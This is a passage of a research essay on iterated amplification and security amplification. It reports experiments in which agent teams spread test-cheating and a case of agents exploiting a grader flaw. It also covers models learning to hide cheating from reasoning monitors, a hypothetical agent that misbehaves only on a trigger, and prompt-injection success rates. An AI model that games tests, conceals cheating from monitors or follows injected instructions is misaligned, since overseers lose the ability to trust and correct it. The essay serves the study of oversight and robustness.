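| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty record, knowing that code that passes the tests counts as accepted | 33% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
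| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an empty record | 32% |

In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after it began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was only 12%. In smaller teams that received a warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the record labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

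This weakens the case for voting, because Christiano's copies talk before they vote. If each of three copies fails 1% of the time, and a failing copy converts each of the others with probability q during the discussion, the majority fails about 3% × [1 − (1 − q)²] of the time. With q = 44%, that is about 2%, twice the rate of a single copy. Voting helps only if q is below roughly 18%. The 44% figure shows that independence between copies needs testing, but it comes from a very different setting, so it isn't an estimate of q for Christiano's scheme.

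The experiments are weaker evidence about the induction as a whole. The models' weights were fixed, so nothing passed from one generation to the next through training. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record, so most of the carry-over disappeared. Copies in an amplified team also start fresh, which should help unless they share a memory. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set has lasting effects, the most important question for distillation.

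The behavior is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An agent that cheats on a faulty test has broken a rule, but it does not necessarily want to harm anyone. In most of the experiments, the experimenters planted the first cheat.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a DeepMind case in which a hundred agents worked together on 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The cheat, which nobody had planted, spread through their shared library and direct messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. The safety group Redwood Research suggests that training models to work as subagents may teach them to copy their peers generally, including misaligned ones. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent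 Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strong such spread is in real incidents. For example, agents that found a message board full of exploits had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

### Guarantees for the trained agent

Even a perfectly benign team has to pass its good behavior on to the next agent. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to check that the program solves them, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. Exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because the copy would have no hidden behavior of its own. But Yudkowsky thought that an AI capable of exact imitation would already be dangerously powerful, and Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on it. Christiano relied instead on informed oversight,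 which should let the overseer recognize an action's hidden purpose, and on training that prevents the worst failures. He said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was "doomed."

Christiano set out two guarantees that each agent must satisfy. The performance guarantee is that the agent does well on average over the tasks it receives. The control guarantee is that it never optimizes for anything incorrigible, on any input. The performance guarantee helps establish the control guarantee, because an amplified team that does well on average can spend much of its time searching for inputs on which the new agent would turn malign. If the search fails 10% of the time, the team misses 10% of its chances to find a flaw and can try again, but this doesn't make the agent malign on 10% of inputs.

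Wei Dai pointed out that a team could be good at checking agents on average and still fail to check the one agent that matters. Christiano replied that about half of the team's work would be checking the current agent repeatedly, so a team that failed at this couldn't be doing well on average. Once an agent seemed safe, developers could also freeze it and test it for much longer. This reply works if the team's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If the team always misses the same kind of flaw, repeated checking has the same weakness as voting on an attack.

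The overseer also can't check everything. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares the overseer to a tax auditor who examines few returns but punishes fraud severely. If audits always detect subversion and cover one action in 10,000, the rate in Christiano's example, the penalty must be more than 9,999 times what the agent gains from undetected subversion. Such a penalty deters only an agent that cares about it. An agent with other aims could behave well until training ends.

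*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that an AI is more likely to exploit a helper whose judgments directly provide its training signal, as the overseer's do here. It treats iterated amplification as a favorable case because developers might steer the optimization away from inputs likely to fool the helper.

### Training for the worst case

Good behavior in training offers limited reassurance. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers an agent that behaves acceptably in all m steps of training and then runs for n steps on the same kinds of input. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, the chance of at least one failure in use is

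n / (m + n + 1)

After a million good steps, the chance of at least one bad step is about 0.1% over the next thousand steps and 50% over the next million. These estimates hold only if the agent can't tell training from use.

In February 2018 Christiano described three techniques that might do better. He considered all of them very difficult, and thought that failing to solve this problem would call into question whether aligned machine learning is feasible.

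The first is adversarial training. However long the adversary searches for inputs that cause terrible behavior, some failures probably remain. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching finds about 24, and a thousand times as much real-world experience would reveal about ten more. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried the method on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. People with special tools searched for violent text that got past a filter meant to block descriptions of injuries.

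An agent could also wait for a signal that no adversary can produce. Christiano's example is an agent that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. Developers can't write that input, but someone may publish the factors one day. Relaxed adversarial training therefore asks the adversary only to describe a situation, α. The overseer estimates

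P(failure in use) ≈ P(α occurs) × P(agent misbehaves, given α)

The overseer has to look inside the agent to estimate the second factor without running the agent on such an input. It also consults copies of the agent it is checking, and these might be malign, so *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests using an older, trusted copy. If the overseer finds a problem, it can search saved versions for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it.

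Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses the related problem of estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically on a given distribution of inputs. Random testing can't easily do this for very rare failures, since a failure that happens once in a billion calls will usually not appear in a hundred million tests. But after two 1,000-call rounds without voting, that failure would happen once in a thousand calls.

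Verification, Christiano's second technique, aims to prove that no input makes the agent misbehave. This requires a formal definition of misbehavior. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition, starting with a small range of simple questions and extending that range through amplification. One reader doubted that this was practical, because verification usually consults the definition an enormous number of times, and each consultation here would be slow. Nobody has written "this agent never works against its users" as a theorem about a neural network, so Lean can't check a proof of it, despite the huge computer-checked proofs of 2026.

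The third technique is interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internal calculations what it is doing and why. Christiano argued that a malign failure requires intelligence, and that a network becomes intelligent only through what it does in training. The parts that would plan something harmful must therefore also run on the training data, where researchers can study them before anything goes wrong. But he warned against repeatedly training away whatever the tools reveal, since this might leave only the failures people can't understand. If the tools showed a potential catastrophe, he wanted developers to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

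Later experiments found a similar effect in models' written reasoning. Vaid reports that Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When they made the monitor part of the training reward and optimized strongly, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. In 2026 Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that models can learn to conceal cheating in this way even if developers penalize only their final actions, and that the concealment can carry over to tasks the models never saw in training.

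## How security amplification makes harmful inputs harder to find

Christiano proposed dividing up each input so that no copy of an agent reads the whole attack. He outlined the idea in October 2016 and argued for it in more detail in 2018. Having the copies vote doesn't stop an attack, because the attack makes every copy fail in the same way.

### Measuring security by the attacker's work

People respond very badly to some inputs, because of a trick, a threat, or a fault in the software that displays the question. Christiano expects even careful people to have many such weaknesses, since complicated systems usually do. An agent that imitates a person inherits these weaknesses, and one trained to win a person's approval may converge on them, because a hard search for whatever the person rates highest is likely to find something the person misjudges.

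Christiano preferred to measure an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, rather than by the share of inputs that do. An agent that fails on one input in a trillion is still insecure if an attacker can easily work out which one. If finding a bad input takes exponentially long, nobody will come across one in practice.

Security amplification starts with a policy A that runs in a second and gives people a day to implement a policy A⁺ that is significantly harder to attack. The difficulty has to grow by some factor in every round. Suppose finding an attack on the first agent takes an hour. If each round doubles that time, finding an attack after 20 rounds takes about 120 years, compared with 21 hours if each round only adds an hour.

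The first agent also has to be fairly secure. If random inputs often make it fail, amplification has little security to build on. Christiano thought a careful human would be secure enough, since other people can't reliably exploit one.

The method removes only weaknesses inherited from the human, not those that the learning process adds or that remain because the network can't learn a more secure policy. One reader pointed out that dividing a task into parts is a kind of programming, so the people who do it can introduce bugs. The method also doesn't protect an overseer from the agent in training, because its distillation step depends on informed oversight.

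If security amplification worked, developers could use a weak but secure agent to score the results of a very large search, with less risk that the search finds something that fools the agent. This would also help with the performance requirement, because the benchmark system gets much of its ability from search.

### One sentence in meta-execution

In meta-execution, copies of an agent exchange messages that contain text and pointers. A pointer leads to another message or to a copy that can answer questions. A copy sees the text of a message but not what the pointers lead to. It can follow a pointer, create a new copy, send a copy a message and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. Following a pointer or sending a message uses one operation from a fixed budget, such as a billion, which a copy shares with the copies it consults.

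Messages and copies never change. When a copy answers a question, the system keeps the original copy and adds a second version that remembers the exchange. A copy therefore only has to know what reply would be helpful, without having to guess how others would use an object it had altered.

Suppose the system receives the sentence "Ann is not playing solitaire."

1. The top copy reads only "What should an agent in state [s] do after receiving input [t]?" The sentence is behind the pointer [t].
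2. The top copy asks a new copy what [t] means. That copy finds that [t] is a string of characters, has other copies divide it into words, and gets back "the sentence with list of words [w]."
3. A separate copy reads each word and nothing else. It answers questions about the word, such as whether it is a name or whether it negates what follows.
4. Other copies use these answers to build the meaning, "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]." The pointer [y] leads to "does not satisfy property [z]," and [z] leads to "is currently performing action [v]."
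5. The top copy receives the meaning in this form and asks what to do about it. To turn the decision into text, the system asks for the first character, then for the rest, and breaks these questions down until the answers are yes or no.

Each copy reads at most one word of the original input. Everything else it reads comes from other copies, which try not to produce anything that would make it misbehave. An attacker who controls the input has to overcome their efforts as well.

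### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano tried the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. He said meta-execution could plausibly deal with them, but he couldn't argue convincingly that it would deal with any of them.

#### A magic phrase

Suppose the agent fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire." Its copies don't know this, so they can't watch for the phrase. A capable enough team of copies might discover the problem, but security amplification has to work even if it doesn't, because the agents may be weak and the attacker may be smarter than them.

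In the example above, no copy reads the three words together, but a copy might still put them together when it restates the sentence. Christiano's defense is for copies to vary their wording at random. The attacker then has to create a situation where copies are likely to produce the phrase anyway. If a copy chooses among 1,000 wordings and only one contains the phrase, the attack works 0.1% of the time, and reliability amplification can reduce such random failures. Nothing will help if the phrase is as common as "one more," because the copies will keep using it by accident.

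Reading a long message word by word would be very slow. But over several rounds, one agent can learn to handle sentences by splitting them into words, and a later agent can handle whole messages by splitting them into sentences.

#### An unreasonably compelling argument

People may judge each other's arguments fairly well but have no defense against arguments from a much more intelligent AI, some of which might convince them of almost anything. Handling single words carefully doesn't prevent this, because someone eventually has to decide whether the argument is right. A copy could judge the argument more abstractly by asking, "Does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" without reading x, a or b.

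Christiano tests an evaluation by asking whether the person would still think they should have been convinced if they fully understood how it happened. If a bad argument passes, one step may contain an error, which another round of amplification can look for, or the person may have misjudged the sequence of steps as a whole.

An argument would obstruct security amplification if it convinced a person, convinced them again when they examined how they had been convinced, and kept convincing them at every further level of examination. No number of rounds could make attacks harder to find than that argument. Christiano couldn't construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack, since the person would endorse their reasoning at every level.

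That doubt relies too much on agreement between copies of one person. Someone who always underrates a certain kind of evidence will underrate it again when checking their own work, so a false conclusion could pass every level. Their endorsement would show that their judgment is consistent, but that judgment could still be wrong.

#### A broken intuition

A person may be able to answer a question in twenty seconds without seeing the steps that led to the answer. Most such answers may be sound, but a few may be wildly unreliable. Christiano's example is someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could make the whole decision depend on that answer.

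Copies can change how they use the intuition even though they can't inspect how it works. They can ask the question in many randomly varied ways, look for reasons to distrust the intuition in this case, and compare the answer with answers to similar questions. They can also treat "this thought experiment makes the agent say that X is extremely important" as one piece of evidence. Christiano thought it was unclear why anyone should call an intuition a weakness if it holds up under all these checks.

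He noted that people can test much of this by acting as the copies. They could compare abstract evaluations of arguments with direct ones, or pick a simple idea and see whether a group can reach decisions without any member encountering it, even when someone writes the inputs to expose a member to it. A summer of experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project made him more optimistic. Still, he expected that even if the method worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had made the system more secure.

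### An argument from complexity

In 2018 Christiano tried to give a general reason why splitting should help. He considered agents that communicate by text, so an attack is a sequence of messages. Suppose every query has a complexity k. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single copy, and k₀ the complexity of foundational queries, which are too simple to split further.

1. Foundational queries are simpler than the simplest attack, so k₀ < kₐ.
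2. The group splits any query above k₀ into simpler pieces, and keeps splitting until every piece is simpler than kₐ.
3. None of these pieces can be an attack, so a query that would have corrupted one copy doesn't corrupt the group.
4. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than kₐ, and the simplest attack on a group made of such groups is more complex still.

The pointers in meta-execution are essential to security amplification because a copy that had to read the whole query before splitting it would already have been exposed to the attack.

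#### Defining complexity

Christiano defined complexity by imagining that someone asks him for a random query. He might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or divide up the space of possible questions and flip coins to choose among the parts. He could use any strategy that isn't actively malicious. If µ(Q) is the probability that he ends up with query Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

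With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A query that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each further bit halves its probability. When the copies choose their queries at random from a distribution η, the complexity of η is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)). This indicates roughly how many draws from µ it would take to get one draw from η.

Half of the time, Christiano supposes, he uses a particular strategy: he draws a query from µ, imagines a group answering it, and picks one of the resulting subqueries at random. Suppose every query has N subqueries, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the queries that can lead to a certain subquery Q′. He draws Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ) and then picks Q′ with probability 1/N. Since he does this half of the time,

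µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

The other strategies can only add to this probability. So Q′ is sure to be no more complex than the query it came from if that query accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the sum. This means that someone who sees only the subquery would rarely guess the original correctly. "When did [a] happen?" easily meets this condition, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the effects of the Spanish flu, or many other topics.

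#### Working through the numbers

With 16 subqueries per query, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so dividing by 2N adds 5 bits to the complexity bound. Suppose 1,024 queries of 60 bits each can lead to the same subquery. Their probabilities add up to 2¹⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰. Dividing by 2⁵ gives 2⁻⁵⁵, so the subquery has a complexity of at most 55 bits.

| Possible original queries, 60 bits each | Complexity of the subquery, at most |
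|---|---|
| 1 | 65 bits |
| 32 | 60 bits |
| 1,024 | 55 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 45 bits |

If every split removes 5 bits and each round adds one split, each round raises the complexity of the simplest attack by at least 5 bits, which makes the attack at least 32 times rarer under µ. Twenty rounds would add at least 100 bits, making it about 10³⁰ times rarer. If rarity is a good measure of difficulty, this meets the 2016 definition, which requires difficulty to grow by a constant factor each round.

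The scheme needs distillation because repeated splitting produces so many pieces. Splitting a 60-bit query seven times brings it down to 25 bits but produces 16⁷ pieces, or about 268 million. Distillation lets an agent trained in one round handle in a single call what would otherwise take a tree of copies.

### How simple an attack could be

The argument fails if some very simple query is already an attack. Christiano estimated how far a red team, people who deliberately look for failures, could rule this out. Someone who invents a query every 30 seconds in a 40-hour week produces roughly 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which would make their two million queries as effective as 20 million to two billion random ones.

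A test equivalent to 100 million random queries is therefore feasible. If attacks made up one query in 100 million, a test of that size would find at least one 63% of the time, and a test three times as large would do so 95% of the time. Christiano said he would be surprised if a careful overseer, briefed on every known problem, failed such a test. He also thought developers could probably strengthen an overseer who failed.

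He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries (27 bits) would not contain an attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (100 bits). He didn't know where attacks would begin to appear between those two numbers. Testing can't settle the question for much of that range, because 10³⁰ queries would take about 32 trillion years at a billion queries per second.

Some other kind of analysis would have to cover the rest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network from its weights, more efficiently than running the network on random samples. But the network's inputs are random numbers from a bell curve, which are very unlike the questions people ask. Also, no such algorithm works on a human overseer.

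### Testing the assumptions

Christiano was sure his definition of complexity wasn't right and expected researchers could improve on it. He thought a better version would need a way of splitting queries in which any small set of subqueries could have come from a much larger set of queries. Without this, an attacker can look for queries with distinctive subqueries. If only one query leads to a particular subquery, the bound allows that subquery to be 5 bits more complex than the query. Nobody has shown that a practical way of splitting queries avoids such cases.

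A more basic problem is that complexity measures how rarely a well-meaning person would produce a query by chance, but an attacker can design one deliberately. Someone who understands how an agent works might write a 100-bit attack in a minute, just as someone who knows a password can type it without trying the alternatives. Raising the complexity of the simplest attack from 60 bits to 100 would make no difference to that person. This objection fails only if the simplest attack becomes more complex than any input the system accepts, or if complex attacks are also hard to design. The 2016 definition, which is based on how long the search takes, is closer to what developers need, but the 2018 argument doesn't directly establish anything about it.

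The argument also depends on cooperative copies forming a cooperative group, which may not happen if they accidentally start a harmful search. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* adds that copies who see only fragments may be unable to use a person's knowledge of how to be helpful and leave the user in control. In the discussion below that post, Christiano recommended that copies ask what to do, given their best guess about a user's values, and never ask which behavior is best according to those values. The first wording leaves room for checking with the user.

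### Safe steps that run a harmful program

A stronger objection, made by a reader in 2018, is that meta-execution can carry out any computation. A group could take a description of any program as input and run it, using pointers as memory and copies to perform each step. Each copy would see only a harmless step, such as comparing two symbols or moving to the next one. The group would do whatever the program's author wanted, even though no copy was corrupt.

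A group that could run such a program might not do so, since the copies might treat an input purely as something to answer questions about. The reader doubted that this would last. Systems often turn out to be able to run arbitrary programs when nobody meant them to. In return-oriented programming, for example, attackers string together fragments of a program already on the machine instead of inserting their own code. The reader expected any group useful enough to answer general questions to have a similar weakness.

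William Saunders added that the protection itself could make the group less secure overall, even if it made each member more secure. If developers accept that some inputs can take over the group, they have to hope that such inputs are hard to find or seldom work. Copies that see very little would also have trouble noticing a takeover.

The complexity argument doesn't rule out this takeover, because it defines safety for one query at a time, and every piece of the takeover can be far simpler than kₐ. To rule it out, the argument's last assumption, that cooperative copies form a cooperative group, would have to hold even when an attacker chooses what the group works on.

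Christiano later wrote in a note added to his 2016 post that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work." He didn't say in the note what had convinced him or what would have to be added.

### Whether longer reasoning makes models more secure

Nobody has trained a series of agents by security amplification and measured whether each was harder to attack than the last. Researchers have tested the simpler idea of letting a single language model reason longer before it answers.

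Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, did this with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, the attacker's success rate usually fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. These tasks included arithmetic with misleading text inserted and questions about web pages that contained hostile instructions. In some cases the rate rose at first, probably because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

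Longer reasoning gave little protection against requests for harmful information when the attacker could keep rewording them. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this more to ambiguity than to weakness in the model, since the model's rules might allow many of the reworded requests.

They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts on the other levels.

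| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

By Christiano's measure, attacks on the highest level were about twice as hard to find as attacks on the lowest, but the three levels in between hardly differed. Zaremba and colleagues note that reasoning only helps a model apply its rules to unfamiliar inputs. The model must already have adequate rules, know them, and be able to tell instructions from data. A group that runs a program hidden in its input can't do the last of these.

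#### Later tests

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored hostile instructions about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Its success at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed in any model.

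The effect reversed when they judged the models' reasoning and ignored the final answers. One model's resistance to hostile instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If every token has a probability p of revealing or doing something harmful, the chance of at least one such token in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. For p = 1 in 10,000, that is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Hiding the reasoning doesn't solve the problem if the model can use tools while it reasons. The copies in meta-execution exchange many messages, so they raise the same concern if an intermediate message can have effects outside the group.

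Christiano's condition that the first agent be fairly secure has a parallel in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attacked three models that read images, each with and without an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. They measured resistance by how low a probability each model assigned to the attacker's target text, with a higher figure meaning more resistance. After 300 attack steps, the most robust model scored 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it. In the least robust model, the instruction lowered the score partway through, and the attack then succeeded. Extra reasoning showed the same pattern, with one open reasoning model gaining little from it until the researchers made its image-processing component more robust.

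McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In 2018, Christiano similarly described security amplification as reducing an unfamiliar input to familiar pieces. But the finding by McDonald and colleagues suggests that extra computation multiplies the security a model already has, and adversarial training had to supply that security first.

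Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that four open reasoning models deliberated less about whether to refuse than the length of their reasoning suggests. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on non-refusals) was 76% to 88%. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning reasoning on left the usual response the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, and it made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

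In all of these experiments, the model reads the entire input before it starts to reason. If its response is largely settled by then, longer reasoning comes too late, but dividing the input beforehand might still help. The 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues is closer to meta-execution because it isolated the subquestions, which weakened the effect of a user's misleading suggestion. But that suggestion was fixed, and nobody searched for one that would still mislead the divided system.

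### What attacks cost in 2026

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker uses, which is very like the difficulty Christiano had in mind. It uses this measure because a success rate over a fixed number of attempts doesn't distinguish attacks that need little computation from those that need a lot. The paper compares ten models from three families at four stages of training. Safety training didn't consistently increase the computation an attack needed from stage to stage. Larger models resisted the most computation-heavy attacks better, but size made little difference to attacks that needed little computation. Within a single model, some kinds of harmful content took up to five times as much computation to obtain as others.

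These results support Christiano's warning that difficulty is not a single number. They also suggest that his minimum requirement, that some measure of difficulty rise in each round, is too weak, because an attacker will use whichever method is still easy.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts worked. Without safeguards, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79% if each had an independent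 17.8% chance of success. Some situations must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, which the average success rate doesn't show.

Newer models resist attacks better. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% when the model reasoned before acting, and to zero across 129 test environments when it didn't, so the extra reasoning brought no benefit here. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the rate for Opus 5 was also zero in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If attempts are independent, each one was about 2.8 times less likely to work against Opus 5.

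Each round of security amplification is supposed to produce a gain like the factor of 2.8 between these two models, though they didn't get it by splitting inputs among copies. The tests also cover a tiny part of the range that concerned Christiano. He wanted to rule out attacks that turn up once in 100 million queries, but if the 129 scenarios are a random sample, zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

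## Why limiting what the overseer sees costs capability

The two requirements conflict most directly over how much of the input the overseer sees. Meta-execution protects an overseer by showing each copy only a small piece of the input. But people can do many things only when they see the whole input, such as translating a sentence, recognizing a face, or telling what someone wants from the way they ask. An overseer who works in small pieces loses those skills, and the agents that learn from it may fall short of the benchmark.

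### Two kinds of overseer

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders pointed out that Christiano's posts support two pictures of the overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with an input. They can read as much of it as time allows, along with whatever their helpers send back. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this limit covers both the original question and every answer from a helper. They have to pass everything else along unread, as copies do with pointers.

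For the size of the query set, Saunders used Christiano's guess that 10⁸ queries are probably safe and 10³⁰ probably aren't, and converted both numbers into amounts of material a person could look at.

| Kind of input | Set of 10⁸ inputs | Set of 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, each in one of 16 shades of gray | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
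| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The smaller set can cover only two arbitrary words, since a 10,000-word vocabulary gives 10,000² = 10⁸ pairs. It allows more words of typical English, because most sequences of words never occur. Even under the looser limit, the overseer sees at most one long sentence or a four-by-six-pixel image.

A person who can receive only finitely many inputs could respond to all of them in advance. Developers could then replace the person with a lookup table of those responses, with several for an input if the person would sometimes choose differently. At 30 seconds per entry, a table for 10⁸ inputs would take about 830,000 hours, or roughly 400 years of full-time work. Nobody could write out 10³⁰ entries, but Saunders's argument doesn't depend on anyone building the table. Anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do some task, however many times the system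 consults it, should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

Wei Dai asked why anyone would still use a human, since people who carry out tiny steps are working as "human transistors" and developers could program the steps directly. Christiano answered that a person restricted to small inputs still has much more expressive power than hand-written code. He gave more weight to the argument that if researchers found an explicit algorithm that worked but was exponentially slow, iterated amplification could turn it into a competitive system.

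| | High-bandwidth overseer | Low-bandwidth overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Can use common sense, intuition and skills that need the whole input | Can use only what people manage to build from small, explicit steps |
| Main danger | One bad input corrupts a copy, which passes the attack to others | Harmless steps add up to a harmful search, or the copies misread the request |
| What people must work out first | How to split hard tasks into pieces that take minutes or hours | How to split tasks into tiny pieces that stay both useful and corrigible, what corrigibility means exactly, and how to approach philosophical questions by explicit rules |

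The philosophical questions include how to make decisions under uncertainty. A high-bandwidth overseer can read a summary of a hard decision and use good judgment without a theory of decisions. A collection of lookup tables has no such judgment, so people would have to give it an explicit procedure for finding and assessing theories. Saunders therefore thought it misleading to describe the low-bandwidth scheme as an AI learning from humans how to reason. People would first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

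He became more nervous about the whole approach once he realized that Christiano meant the low-bandwidth version. He also warned against finding the scheme plausible with a high-bandwidth overseer in mind and then counting Christiano's confidence as further support, because Christiano was mostly confident about the low-bandwidth version.

The same caution applies to experiments. The 2018 programming relay and the work by Radhakrishnan and colleagues both tested something like high-bandwidth oversight, since the relay's players could read pages of notes and the isolated subquestions in the other work were complete sentences. The shuffling task, also from 2018, was closer to low-bandwidth oversight because it had only 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible questions. But its overseer was a program with a known method, so the task could not test whether a human loses skill by seeing less.

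High-bandwidth experiments are still informative about the low-bandwidth version, because people who can't do a task in large pieces won't manage it in small ones, and people who can may be able to split the pieces further. Wei Dai suggested having a high-bandwidth system design the low-bandwidth overseer, in case unaided people aren't clever enough. Another reader worried that a corrupted system could hide an attack in its design and corrupt the people who checked it. One answer was that the design work might need a much smaller system, which would be less likely to contain a corrupted copy. For example, if each copy has a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of becoming corrupted, a group of 10¹⁵ copies has a 99% chance of staying clean, while a group of 10²⁰ would contain about a thousand corrupted copies.

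### Translating a sentence in pieces

Wei Dai used translation as his example of a skill that people can use only on whole inputs. Good translators often can't explain how they get from one language to another.

Suppose the copies have to translate the second sentence of this passage into French: "A ball came over the fence. I saw her duck." The sentence could mean that the speaker saw a woman's pet duck (*J'ai vu son canard*) or saw the woman lower her head (*Je l'ai vue se baisser*). A translator who reads both sentences will choose the second meaning, probably without noticing the first. Each time the passage is split among the copies, they lose some of the context that the translator used.

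| What one copy reads | What the copy no longer knows |
|---|---|
| "I saw her duck" | A ball was coming, which makes the movement much more likely than the bird |
| "her duck" | The phrase follows "saw," which allows "duck" to be a verb |
| "duck" | The word follows "her," which rules out many other uses |

Christiano recovers the meaning by listing possible meanings for each part, combining them, and asking how plausible each combination is. "Saw" can mean seeing or cutting, "her" can refer to the woman or to something she owns, and "duck" can be the bird or the movement. Of the eight combinations, three are grammatical: seeing the bird, seeing the movement, and cutting the bird. Another copy then has to ask which of the three fits the previous sentence, and another has to supply the fact that people lower their heads when a ball flies at them.

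With enough questions, the copies can choose the right meaning, but only if they realize there is something to ask. A copy that knows only the bird meaning will translate the sentence confidently and wrongly. Wei Dai thought this would be common, because someone with a shallow understanding of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous. He gave Christiano a subtler sentence to work through. Christiano's first few splits found only the obvious meaning, and Christiano said that finding the other would take a much deeper tree of questions.

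#### Harder lessons and missing explanations

The pieces of a task may also be harder to learn than the whole task. Machine learning could already produce good translations in 2018, but Wei Dai knew of no system that could learn to apply linguistics, which the copies would have to do to translate this way. Today's language models can discuss grammar, so this example is weaker now. In his other example, a network might learn to predict a property of a molecule directly from measurements, whereas copies that reason explicitly might have to simulate quantum mechanics. Christiano replied that the copies need only whatever structure lets the directly trained network succeed. That structure may sometimes be a rule of thumb that works for no visible reason, and someone would then have to show that it is safe to use.

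A tree of copies also has difficulty learning from mistakes. If a customer returns a bad translation, ordinary training adjusts every weight in a network according to how much it contributed to the error. The human in a tree of copies doesn't change, and it's unclear which of many small answers was at fault. Saunders suggested starting from the corrected translation and working back down the tree, asking at each point which answer would have to change. Christiano expected instead to add the mistake to a store of past experience that later copies could consult.

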